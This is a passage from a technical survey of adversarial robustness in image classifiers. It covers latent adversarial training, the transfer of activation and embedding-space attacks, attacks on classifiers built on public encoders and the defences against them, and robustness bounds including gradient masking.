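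With budgets set this way, Kumari and colleagues ran PGD on the activations of classifiers that had been adversarially trained on pixels. The networks were much easier to fool through their later layers than through their input. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers. Adversarial training had made the whole network less sensitive to small random changes in its input, but it did not consistently improve the later parts taken alone.

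Because the budgets are so permissive, this does not establish that an attacker could exploit the later layers by changing pixels. Kumari and colleagues tried to do so with an attack that repeats two steps. It first finds a harmful edit to the activations at a chosen layer, then searches, within the usual pixel budget, for an image whose activations come as close as possible to the edited ones.

The resulting images were about as effective as those from ordinary PGD. They reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 47.46%, compared with 47.41% for ten-step PGD, and on CIFAR-100 to 22.87%, compared with 23.01%. On MNIST the new attack did better, reducing accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD. The best results all came from the first or second layer tested, not from the deeper layers, where direct edits easily fooled the model. One plausible reason is that few of the harmful edits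 at deeper layers have a matching image within the pixel budget.

### Latent adversarial training

Kumari and colleagues also used the edits for training. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) had already trained networks in a similar way, perturbing intermediate activations using gradients saved from the previous batch, with almost no extra computation. According to Kumari and colleagues, that method improved accuracy on ordinary images but made networks only slightly more robust, and only against basic attacks.

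Their own method, latent adversarial training, starts from a classifier that has already undergone adversarial training on pixels. Each further update uses two attacks, a PGD attack on the pixels and a PGD attack on the activations of one layer, and minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

ω · (loss on the attacked image) + (1 − ω) · (loss on the edited activations)

A network's overall sensitivity is at most the product of the sensitivities of its earlier and later layers, so making the later layers less sensitive should help make the whole network less sensitive.

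They compared this with two other uses of the same few rounds of extra training. One continued the ordinary adversarial training on pixels, and the other replaced the adversarial edits with random noise. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD on the pixels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine.

| Dataset | Pixel attacks only | Pixel attacks and random noise | Latent adversarial training |
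|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

The gain of almost seven points took only two passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. Random noise produced almost no gain on CIFAR-10, so the improvement came from choosing the edits adversarially. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 87.27% to 87.80%, but fell by about two points on Restricted ImageNet.

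These results are for the best layer on each dataset, so they could overstate the method's benefit. But when Kumari and colleagues picked one of four layers at random for each update, the CIFAR-10 network still reached 53.50%, so the gain does not depend on finding one particular layer. Training always included pixel attacks, so the experiment supports activation edits as a supplement to adversarial training on inputs but does not test them as a replacement.

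### What later work made of the result

Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, which reduced its robust accuracy from the reported 53.04% to 49.12%. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, so a lead of about five points remained under the stronger attack. Croce and Hein did not test the two control networks, which would have given a cleaner comparison. By this measure latent adversarial training was a useful improvement, but another adversarially trained network, from Engstrom and colleagues, reached about the same robustness without it, at 49.25%.

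Later researchers put activation edits to other uses. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) applies them at several layers to make a low-compute form of adversarial training more reliable. Casper and colleagues hoped that training with such edits would protect a model against failures its developers had not foreseen. They state that they are not defending against an attacker with access to the activations. They see the unreachable states as an advantage because an edit may trigger a harmful behaviour even when the developers cannot find an input that does.

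In their image experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, and these made the classifier give a wrong label whenever a certain patch or object appeared. They then trained the classifier further on clean data, using pixel attacks, activation edits or random changes to the activations. They tested it on the eight triggers and on 18 kinds of attack that the training had not included.

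Training on activation edits gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness throughout. On a measure combining the two, the improvement was 68% greater than with pixel attacks, both for unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% greater for trojans triggered by a natural object. Training on pixel attacks made most networks more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

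Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose which one to edit based on clean and robust performance, so a developer who has to guess the layer may do worse. They also didn't test against FGSM or PGD, because one of the methods used similar attacks in training. Their result therefore concerns unfamiliar failures and neither confirms nor contradicts the gain that Kumari and colleagues measured under PGD. In text classification, the advantage over editing the word embeddings was only about 1%.

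### Why activation edits rarely carry over to another model

Two classifiers can receive the same pixels, but their activations have no common format. The third number in one network's embedding may respond to fur and the third number in another's to wheels, even if the two networks always give the same answer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 paper, proves this observation for pairs of linear models that compute the same function. For example, Network 1 represents a photograph as (2, 1) and uses the first number as its score. Network 2 stores the same numbers in reverse, as (1, 2), and uses the second. Both give a score of 2, and any change to the photograph affects both scores equally. But if an attacker subtracts 3 from the first number of each embedding, Network 1's score falls to −1, while Network 2's embedding becomes (−2, 2) and its score is still 2.

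The same argument works if we replace the swap with any rotation or reflection, written as a matrix Q. Let φ(x) be the first network's embedding, a vector of H numbers, and let the network's score be w · φ(x), where w holds the head's weights. The second network uses the embedding Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. Since Q⁻¹ = Qᵀ for a rotation or reflection, the two transformations cancel, so the scores are always equal and an input attack transfers perfectly between the networks.

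An edit r changes the first network's score by w · r, but the second network's score by w · Qr. Under a limit on its Euclidean length, the most effective edit to the first network points in the direction of w. The fraction of its effect that remains in the second network is

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

If Q is random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction. R then averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H, or about 3% for an embedding of 1,000 numbers. The edit is as likely to push the second network's score the wrong way as the right way, and it usually moves the score very little.

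Real classifiers do not differ by a random rotation, so we cannot infer their behavior from the proof. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* found that activation edits failed to transfer between ImageNet classifiers. Earlier experiments from the same project, in 2025, compared activation edits with pixel changes, using a single perturbation for all images. A perturbation added to the pixels worked about as well on other classifiers as on the one it was made for, or slightly less well. Edits at a hidden layer were just as successful on the original classifier but largely ineffective on others, even those with the same architecture.

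Edits to representations fail to transfer between models because the models' representations differ. In language models, edits also failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they did transfer when the models' internal representations were closely aligned. Classifiers built on the same frozen public encoder all receive exactly the same embedding, so they are aligned by construction.

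### Early and late defences in a system that transmits text

An attacker can also target a different layer from the one defended. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where to Defend?* using DeepSC, a neural network that sends sentences over a noisy radio link. The transmitter turns each word into a vector, passes the vectors through a Transformer encoder, and compresses the result from 128 numbers per word to 16. The receiver reverses these steps to reconstruct the sentence.

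Slim and colleagues injected perturbations at three points: the word vectors, the encoder's output and the compressed signal. They call the first the "embedding", although it comes before the encoder. All three are activation edits. The attacker doesn't alter the text or interfere with the radio signal in the air. Public weights would help the attacker compute an edit, but injecting it requires access to the transmitter, for instance through tampered firmware. The attacker maximises the error in the reconstructed sentence in every case, so the study varies the injection point but not the objective.

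Each reconstruction's BLEU score measures its overlap with the original wording on a scale from 0 to 1. On speeches from the European Parliament, with steady background noise, the undefended system scored about 0.71 when attacked at the word vectors, 0.10 at the encoder's output and 0.96 at the compressed signal.

Adversarial training at the word vectors raised the score under attack at the word vectors by 0.149 and the score under attack at the encoder's output by 0.615. Training at the encoder's output raised the score under attack there by less, 0.537, and lowered the score under attack at the word vectors by 0.444. On speeches from the UK Parliament, it lowered the score under attack at the word vectors by 0.587.

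Part of that loss occurs even without an attack. Training at the encoder's output lowered the European Parliament score by 0.26 on unperturbed sentences, whereas training at the word vectors lowered it by only 0.086. The rest may reflect which layers each defence trains to handle perturbations. A perturbation at the word vectors passes through the whole network, so every later layer learns to handle it. A perturbation at the encoder's output enters after the encoder, which therefore never learns to handle a disturbed input and may amplify one. Slim and colleagues leave tests of amplification to future work. Training at both points kept most of the benefit against attacks at the encoder's output and substantially reduced the harm at the word vectors.

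Kumari and colleagues fitted the budget to each layer, but Slim and colleagues used the same budget of 0.3 per number at all three points. The differences in damage therefore partly reflect how much a change of 0.3 matters at each point. They could predict the order of damage without running an attack, by multiplying the budget by the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries at each point. This applies Goodfellow and colleagues' linear-model reasoning to activations. Slim and colleagues' PGD attack took steps of size 1, more than three times the budget, so each number jumped to its limit at every step. Smaller steps might find more damaging edits.

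The asymmetry was much weaker when the signal strength also fluctuated. The gain from training and attacking at the encoder's output shrank from 0.537 to 0.155, and the loss at the word vectors shrank from 0.444 to 0.066. The asymmetry also did not extend to a second task, in which Slim and colleagues replaced the sentence decoder with a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. Three of the four defences, including the one at the word vectors, collapsed during training and gave nearly every review the same label. Only training at the compressed signal left a working classifier. Under attack at the word vectors, it was 5 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the undefended classifier on film reviews and about 31 points less on Yelp reviews.

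## Attacking a classifier through its public encoder

An outsider usually cannot edit the activations inside a company's classifier, but can often send it an altered photograph. If the company built the classifier on a public encoder, the attacker can download the same encoder, search for an image whose embedding has moved far away or close to a chosen target, and submit that image. The attacker never needs the head or the company's labels. This is the main practical argument for worrying about embedding-space attacks, and it has three premises:

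- The attacker knows which encoder the classifier uses.
- The company's own training has left that encoder nearly unchanged.
- Moving the embedding changes the label.

Each premise can fail. The company may keep its choice of encoder secret or retrain the encoder heavily. In the golden retriever example, version C kept its label even though it moved furthest from the original.

### Hidden layers and unseen classifiers

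Researchers first used hidden layers this way in a harder setting, where the attacker has no part of the target and must work on a substitute. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019), begin with an image x′ from an ordinary output-space attack on the substitute. They record how x′ changed the activations at layer l. They then search for a new image x″, within the same pixel budget, that maximises

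(f_l(x″) − f_l(x)) · (f_l(x′) − f_l(x))

This product grows as the activations move further in the direction the first attack found. The budget limits the change to the pixels but not the change at layer l, so the activations can often move further.

The substitute was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Twenty steps of FGSM with momentum lowered the accuracy of three other networks to 33.8–45.1%. Replacing ten of those steps with steps of the new attack lowered it further, to 30.4–37.7%, but was less effective on the substitute itself, leaving 11.3% accuracy instead of 5.7%. The improvement over the Carlini–Wagner attack, which transfers poorly, was much larger, with accuracy on the three networks falling from 84–91% to 42–57%.

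The best layer was late in the network but not at the end. Huang and colleagues attribute this to two opposing trends. In later layers, the direction found by the output-space attack lines up better with a direction that fools many networks. But in the last layers, the substitute's boundary between categories becomes almost perfectly straight, and other networks do not share that exact boundary. To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues added three layers near the end of a ResNet-18, with or without nonlinear steps between them. The attack weakened less in the late layers when the nonlinear steps were present, as the explanation predicts.

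*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang et al., 2020) describes an attack meant to make an unseen ImageNet classifier give a chosen wrong label. The attacker trains small classifiers on the hidden layers of a ResNet-50, each estimating the probability that the activations came from an image of the target category. The attack then perturbs an image, within a budget of 16/255, to raise these probabilities and push the activations away from their original values. The table shows how often three other networks gave the chosen label. Each figure averages 75,000 attacks.

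| Objective on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss only | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| One hidden layer | 19.4% | 13.6% | 7.1% |
| Five hidden layers | 38.6% | 31.0% | 15.1% |
| Five hidden layers and output loss | 57.9% | 43.5% | 22.9% |

They chose the layers by testing on DenseNet-121, so the results in that column may be slightly inflated, but the ranking is the same for the two networks they didn't use to choose the layers.

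Inkawhich and colleagues then measured how much each attack raised the target category's probability at every layer. The output-only attack had a large effect in the last few layers of ResNet-50 and very little effect anywhere in DenseNet-121. It had exploited features near the output that are specific to ResNet-50. The hidden-layer attacks disrupted both networks throughout.

Adding the output loss to a hidden-layer attack was less useful when the two networks had different labels. When the substitute was trained on 15 broad categories and the target on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, adding the loss raised the five-layer attack's success only from 12.2% to 12.6%. In the reverse case, it lowered success from 45.5% to 36.3%. Someone attacking a private head may face a similar mismatch, because the head's categories may match none of the attacker's labels.

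### Why these attacks carry over when activation edits do not

The attackers here use activations only to choose a change, which they then make to the pixels. These results therefore need not conflict with *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, which found that activation edits fail on other classifiers.

The two networks in the earlier example store the same two numbers in opposite orders, so editing the first number lowered only Network 1's score. If the attacker instead finds pixels that move Network 1's embedding from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), Network 2 computes the embedding (1, −1) from those pixels, and both scores fall from 2 to −1.

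The same holds for any rotation or reflection Q. If the networks' embeddings are φ(x) and Q⁻¹φ(x), then

‖Q⁻¹φ(x′) − Q⁻¹φ(x)‖ = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

If two networks' embeddings differ only by a rotation, an altered image moves both embeddings by the same distance, so an embedding-space attack computed on one network works equally well on the other. An activation edit doesn't transfer in the same way, because it skips the step in which the second network maps the pixels into its own coordinates. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so altered images transfer only partly.

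### Moving the embedding until the label changes

An attacker who has the target's own encoder does not need a substitute. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvEncoder, which produces a single perturbation to add to every image. It trains a generator network to push the embeddings of altered images away from those of the originals. The attacker needs some photographs to train the generator, but does not need the data used to train the encoder or the head.

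Moving an image's embedding far from the original was not enough to reliably fool a classifier. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, some altered images had moved a long way but stayed within their original category. Others had left their category in the embedding space, but a classifier trained on top of the encoder still labelled them correctly. AdvEncoder therefore also rewards changes to an image's fine texture, on which image classifiers rely heavily.

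They tested it on small ResNet-18 encoders from fourteen pre-training methods, with four classification tasks and a budget of 10/255. Average success ranged across methods from 67% to 83% for encoders pre-trained on ImageNet and from 61% to 88% for those pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The lowest single result was 30%. Moving the embedding usually changed the label, but how often depended heavily on the encoder, the task and the attacker's photographs.

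Zhou and colleagues also compared AdvEncoder with older attacks that need a classifier. They gave those attacks a head trained on the encoder's pre-training dataset, then tested all the attacks on a different task, classifying STL-10 photographs into ten categories. Across six encoders, AdvEncoder succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 46% for the original universal perturbation attack, so having a head trained for another task gave the older attack no advantage over AdvEncoder. The comparison did not include an attacker with access to the target classifier's own head.

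Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, came closer to that comparison. They attacked vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use an attention matrix to set how much each patch draws on the others. For each image, their attack computes a separate perturbation that moves the embedding and shifts attention away from the patches that originally received most of it. At a budget of 2/255, it changed the label for 97.4% to 98.4% of images, depending on the model. Moving the embedding alone changed the label for 96.5% to 98.1%, and PGD with the head and correct labels did so for 99.8% to 100%. The attack did not need the head to succeed against these undefended classifiers, but because almost every attack succeeded, the test gives little evidence of how much the head would help against a more robust model.

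The gap was wider when the head made a prediction for every pixel. With DINOv2 as the encoder and a budget of 8/255, the typical error in estimated depth rose from 0.49 to 1.44 when the attack targeted the embedding and to 1.50 when it targeted attention. An attack with access to the depth head raised it to 2.60. On segmentation, however, the attention attack matched the one that used the head, reducing the overlap with the correct regions from 0.42 to about 0.01. The attacker does not need to know the task, but how well an internal target works depends on the task.

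### Matching a chosen photograph

An untargeted attacker relies on chance for the new embedding to fall across one of the head's boundaries. A targeted attacker relies less on chance, because if an altered image has exactly the same embedding as another photograph, any head will give the two the same output. The difficulty is getting the embeddings close enough within the pixel budget.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, tested how close is close enough. The attacker picks a photograph, which they call the threat image, and trains a generator to alter other images so that their embeddings match it. The generator minimises

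2 · ‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂

where x_t is the threat image. The first term is the targeted objective that Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2016, and the second keeps the alteration small. The attack succeeds only if an unseen head gives the altered image the same label as the threat image. A different wrong label counts as a failure.

The table shows the average success rate across ten encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Animals-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal.

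| Images used to train the generator | CIFAR-10 task | STL-10 task | Animals-10 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Animals-10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

The attacker does not need the task's labels, but having photographs similar to the task's helps. Without them, success on Animals-10 fell as low as 21% for one encoder. The choice of threat image mattered less. With nine other threat images, average success ranged from 84% to 100%.

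The attack needs a separate perturbation for each image. When Lei and colleagues optimised a single shared perturbation, average success on Animals-10 fell from nearly 100% to 9%. The shared perturbation works poorly because the embeddings of different images have to move in different directions to reach the same target.

Matching by cosine distance had a success rate of 100% on some encoders and 0% on others. Lei and colleagues suggest that cosine distance does not measure changes in the embedding's length.

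Lei and colleagues do not give a numerical pixel limit, so their success rates are not directly comparable with AdvEncoder's. They report that increasing the weight on the embedding term from 2 to 5 made the alterations noticeable.

### When the attacker's encoder differs from the target's

Fine-tuning makes the target's encoder differ from the public copy. Lei and colleagues tested the attack under this condition by training six encoders together with their heads on STL-10. Average success remained between 84% and 100%. Success fell most, from 98.9% to 70.7%, for the ReSSL encoder with a generator trained on CIFAR-10. They argue that a well-trained encoder changes little during fine-tuning. However, this was a mild test because the encoders were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten categories with STL-10. A task that requires the encoder to learn very different features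 might disrupt the attack more.

A company also has a reason not to change the encoder much, because the encoder is useful for what it has already learned. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a classifier on STL-10 using different learning rates for the encoder. Accuracy on unaltered images was 77.8% at a rate of 0.0001, 56.1% at 0.001 and 24.5% at 0.01. Ordinary fine-tuning may tolerate larger steps, but changing the encoder too much still risks losing what it has learned.

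The attack is harder if the attacker downloads the wrong encoder. Silva and colleagues made adversarial images on one version of CLIP and tried them on three other image-and-text models, including a version of CLIP with a different architecture. When the task was to find an image's caption, the combined attack succeeded only 2.4% to 6.4% of the time.

Lei and colleagues had more success across encoders, but their attacks produced the chosen label anywhere from 3.6% to 99.9% of the time on encoders from other pre-training methods. Those encoders all shared an architecture and pre-training images, which probably helped the attacks transfer. Keeping the encoder's identity secret therefore offers some protection, although an attacker can make a separate image for each popular encoder and try them all.

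### Defending the classifier

A classifier's developers can try to harden only the head and leave the shared encoder unchanged. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a traffic-sign task in their 2024 paper, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. The attack changes the embedding before it reaches the head, and if the changed embedding closely matches one from another category, no head can reliably tell the two apart.

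Their own defence, Gen-AF, is designed to limit changes to the encoder. It first trains the whole classifier on images altered by PGD, with a learning rate fifty times lower for the encoder than for the head. An extra loss term penalises changes in the distances between image embeddings. To recover accuracy, Gen-AF then trains on unaltered images, updating only the 20% of layers that matter least for robustness. The PGD images come from an output-space attack on the full classifier, so Gen-AF uses output-space training to defend against embedding-space attacks.

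*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) combines three encoders, each with its own head. Two are public encoders from different pre-training methods, hardened by adversarial training. The third is a private encoder trained only on unaltered local images. The system gives more weight to whichever branch is more confident. If m is a branch's highest category probability, its weight is proportional to

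m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

The private branch tends to be most confident on ordinary images, and the hardened branches on adversarial ones.

The table compares defences for one encoder, pre-trained on ImageNet and used for STL-10. The encoder was pre-trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered copy. The figures without a defence come from the Zero-Sacrifice experiments.

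| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 46.2% |
| PGD adversarial training | 22.2% | 19.0% |
| TRADES | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Gen-AF | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| Zero-Sacrifice | 82.1% | 73.3% |

The TRADES classifier loses only 0.1 points under AdvEncoder. A perturbation made for the public encoder largely stops working once training has changed the encoder enough, but it is hard to change the encoder that much and keep it useful.

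*Zero-Sacrifice* states that Gen-AF lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.99% to 68.69%, but these figures come from different encoders. In Gen-AF's own results, accuracy on STL-10 rose from 81.99% to 82.14% with a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, and from 62.81% to 68.69% with one pre-trained on ImageNet. Gen-AF did lower accuracy on other tasks, such as CIFAR-10, where the average across ten encoders pre-trained on the same dataset fell from 93.1% to 85.5%.

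The Zero-Sacrifice defence avoids most of that loss of accuracy. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, it raised average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 task from 93.3% to 93.6% on unaltered images and from 22.4% to 78.3% under AdvEncoder. Individual encoders sometimes lost accuracy, by up to 3.8 points on this task.

Some of its largest gains on unaltered images depend on a weak baseline. Average accuracy on house numbers rose from 66.4% to 94.6%, but ordinary training had already reached about 93% with the same kind of encoder in the Gen-AF experiments. The gains under attack are more impressive. Accuracy on house numbers rose from 13.1% to 87.0%.

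The hardened encoders can also serve new tasks without further adversarial training. Encoders hardened only on CIFAR-10 averaged 55.0% accuracy on traffic signs under attack, compared with 17.2% for encoders without the defence and 74.9% for encoders hardened on traffic signs.

Much of this protection comes from using encoders that the attacker did not attack, which violates the assumption that the attacker has the target's encoder. In a test on Animals-10, a single undefended encoder had 35.5% accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack. Combining three encoders without adversarial training raised accuracy to 59.4%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 74.7%. Combining encoders therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the gain.

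All these accuracies under attack were measured on images made with the original public encoder, so they do not measure resistance to an attacker who has the hardened weights and attacks them directly. Gen-AF may be especially exposed to such an attacker because it computes its PGD images once, before training starts, so it never trains against attacks on its updated weights.

AdvEncoder is also untargeted. Lei and Yang helped develop the Zero-Sacrifice defence before publishing their targeted attack, but did not test the attack against either defence.

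## What robustness of one kind implies about the other

Zhou and colleagues trained Gen-AF against output-space attacks to make it resist embedding-space attacks, but this isn't guaranteed to work. For a classifier with a linear head, robustness in embedding space reliably implies robustness in output space, because the label cannot change if the embedding cannot move far. The embedding may still move far, however, even if the label never changes.

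### From a stable embedding to a stable label

A linear head stores a weight vector w_k for each category k and computes the score s_k = w_k · z. Let y be the category with the highest score and j any rival. The margin, m_j = s_y − s_j, is the lead of y over j. If an attack adds v to the embedding, the margin changes by (w_y − w_j) · v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this product is at most the length of w_y − w_j times the length of v. So if no permitted change to the input moves the embedding by more than r, category y stays ahead of j whenever

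r < m_j / ‖w_y − w_j‖

The attacker cannot change the label y if this inequality holds for every other label j. The right-hand side is the distance from the embedding to the boundary where y and j tie, so every such boundary must be farther away than the attacker can move the embedding. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) prove this result in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*.

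Suppose the embedding is (10, 0.3) and there is one rival, with w_y − w_j = (0, 2). The margin is 0.6 and the boundary is 0.3 away. The table compares two possible moves.

| Embedding | Distance moved | Cosine similarity to original | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.3) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Original |
| (10, −0.05) | 0.35 | 0.9994 | −0.1 | Changed |
| (−10, 0.3) | 20 | −0.998 | 0.6 | Original |

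The label changes only when the embedding crosses the decision boundary, so a tiny move straight towards the boundary can change it, while a move parallel to the boundary can nearly reverse the embedding without changing the label.

A cosine similarity of 0.99 or even 0.999 is therefore no guarantee by itself. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive the similarity that a label needs when the head adds no constants to its scores. If D is the distance to the nearest boundary, the label is safe when the similarity exceeds

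√(1 − (D/‖z‖)²)

In the example this comes to 0.9996, and the first move falls just short of it.

Nern and colleagues tested their condition on two encoders given output-space adversarial training, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze each encoder and trained linear heads for new tasks, including classifying photographs of scenes such as forests and streets from the Intel Image dataset. They used an attack to estimate how far each image's embedding could move.

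| Encoder trained on | Task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition kept its label under attack. Many images that did not meet it also kept theirs, because the condition assumes that the embedding's largest possible movement points directly at the nearest boundary, and it usually does not. Experiments on self-supervised image encoders and bird-sound classifiers also support the derivation.

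The ImageNet encoder's results differ so much between tasks because its embeddings are stable only for some kinds of image. Attacks moved its embeddings by an average of 1.27 for ImageNet photographs and 2.75 for Intel Image, but 15.7 for CIFAR-10 pictures, which are tiny and had to be enlarged. Fine-tuning can also destroy that stability. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but the average movement rose from 0.98 to 8.93 and robust accuracy fell to 3.9%.

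They also prove that, for cross-entropy, the average rise in classification loss under attack is at most twice the length of the head's longest weight vector, times the average distance the embedding moves. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the bound is 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, while the measured rise was 0.74. Penalising large weights during training reduced the measured rise to 0.46. This reduction is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because halving all the head's weights halves both the margin and ‖w_y − w_j‖, which can lower the loss under attack without moving any embedding further from a boundary.

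*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion theoretically for a two-layer network whose inputs are mixtures of a few underlying features. If adversarial pre-training leaves each hidden unit responding to a single feature, a head trained later on unaltered data is robust too. Ordinary pre-training can reach its optimum with hidden units that don't protect the later head in this way.

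### From a stable label to the embedding

Even if no permitted change to the input alters the label, the embedding may still move. A head with ten categories compares ten scores, and all the comparisons follow from nine weight differences, w_1 − w_10 through w_9 − w_10. If the embedding has 768 numbers, at least 759 independent directions are at right angles to all nine differences. Moving the embedding in any of these directions leaves the label and all ten probabilities unchanged.

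Moving the embedding in those directions therefore does not help an output-space attack, and output-space adversarial training does not directly penalize it. The embedding may still be stable there, because an encoder trained only for the ten categories may hardly respond to anything else in the picture. But a stable label does not show that the embedding is stable, and a public encoder represents much more than any one task requires.

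The 759 directions can strongly affect a different head's output. One head might identify a dog's breed while another, on the same encoder, identifies whether the dog is indoors. Robust breed labels are no evidence that the second head's labels are robust.

With 1,000 categories, the 999 differences between weight vectors can span all 768 embedding dimensions, in which case moving the embedding in any direction changes the scores. Even then, an unchanged label does not limit how far the embedding has moved, because a linear head without bias terms ranks the categories the same way however much the embedding is scaled up.

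Keeping every score difference nearly constant is a much stronger requirement. Put the weight differences into the rows of a matrix D, and let s be its smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which D can change a vector's length. If s is above zero, then

‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ‖D(z′ − z)‖ / s

If s is 0.1 and the score differences change by a vector of length 0.5, the embedding has moved by at most 5. With ten categories and a 768-dimensional embedding, s is zero, so the formula gives no limit.

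This suggests that training on all the probabilities should stabilise an embedding more than training on the label alone. TRADES does this by penalising changes in the predicted probabilities. These probabilities determine every difference between scores, but when one category has a probability of nearly 100%, the other scores can change considerably with little effect on the probabilities, so the penalty is weak.

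### Multiplying sensitivities

Heads with several layers have no single set of weight differences, but a similar bound uses Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs are never further apart than L times the distance between its inputs. With constants L_f for the encoder and L_h for the head's scores,

‖h(f(x′)) − h(f(x))‖ ≤ L_h ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_h L_f ‖x′ − x‖

Latent adversarial training also relies on the fact that a classifier's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its encoder's and head's constants. But the classifier's scores can be stable even when one of those constants is large. For example, suppose an encoder turns a single number a into (a, 1000a), and the head uses only the first coordinate. The classifier's Lipschitz constant is 1, so its output moves no farther than the input, while the embedding moves about 1,000 times as far. The product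 is about 1,000, which is a valid upper bound but far above the true value.

Even a small Lipschitz constant can allow the embedding to move far. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph by 8/255 is a Euclidean change of about 12.2. With L_f = 1, the embedding could therefore move by as much as 12.2, many times the distance to the boundary in the example above. Computing the constant exactly is also intractable for general neural networks, even in the neighbourhood of a single image, as Nern and colleagues note.

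### When the attack is too weak

The margin condition depends on the largest embedding movement that any permitted input can cause, but an attack may not find it. If a boundary is 0.3 away and PGD moves the embedding by 0.2, the label may look safe even though another permitted image would move the embedding by 0.35. Nern and colleagues measured movement with an attack, so even the images that met their condition have no strict guarantee.

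The error can be large when the model lacks useful gradients, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels before encoding the image. Rounding usually removes a very small change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. Both the classification loss and the embedding will seem hard to change. But a budget of 8/255 can push almost any pixel value to a neighbouring level, so the attacker can still alter the encoder's input substantially.

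*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh partly. Against defences that use steps such as rounding, the attacker runs the model normally but calculates the gradient as if the step were absent. Against defences that add randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that showed no sign of masking.

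Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, random guessing finds failures that a gradient search misses, a larger budget does not make an attack more successful, an unlimited budget does not make it succeed every time, and black-box attacks beat white-box ones. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) reports the last symptom in two defences, CAAA and SODEF, against which black-box attacks were stronger than AutoAttack. Giving AutoAttack more steps and restarts also cut SODEF's robust accuracy by about 9%, but made little difference to the other defences.

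Masking can also arise by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) traces one case to a training method that gives some examples more weight in the loss. The weakness was hard to detect without rescaling the class scores. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compares 19 defended models and finds that standard PGD overestimated the robustness of four of them by more than 7%. One of the four made unusually high-confidence predictions, and another had class scores close to zero.

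Comparisons of output-space and embedding-space robustness can mislead because either attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. If embedding-space training appears to prevent changes to the predicted label, the output-space attack may just have failed to find an input that changes it.

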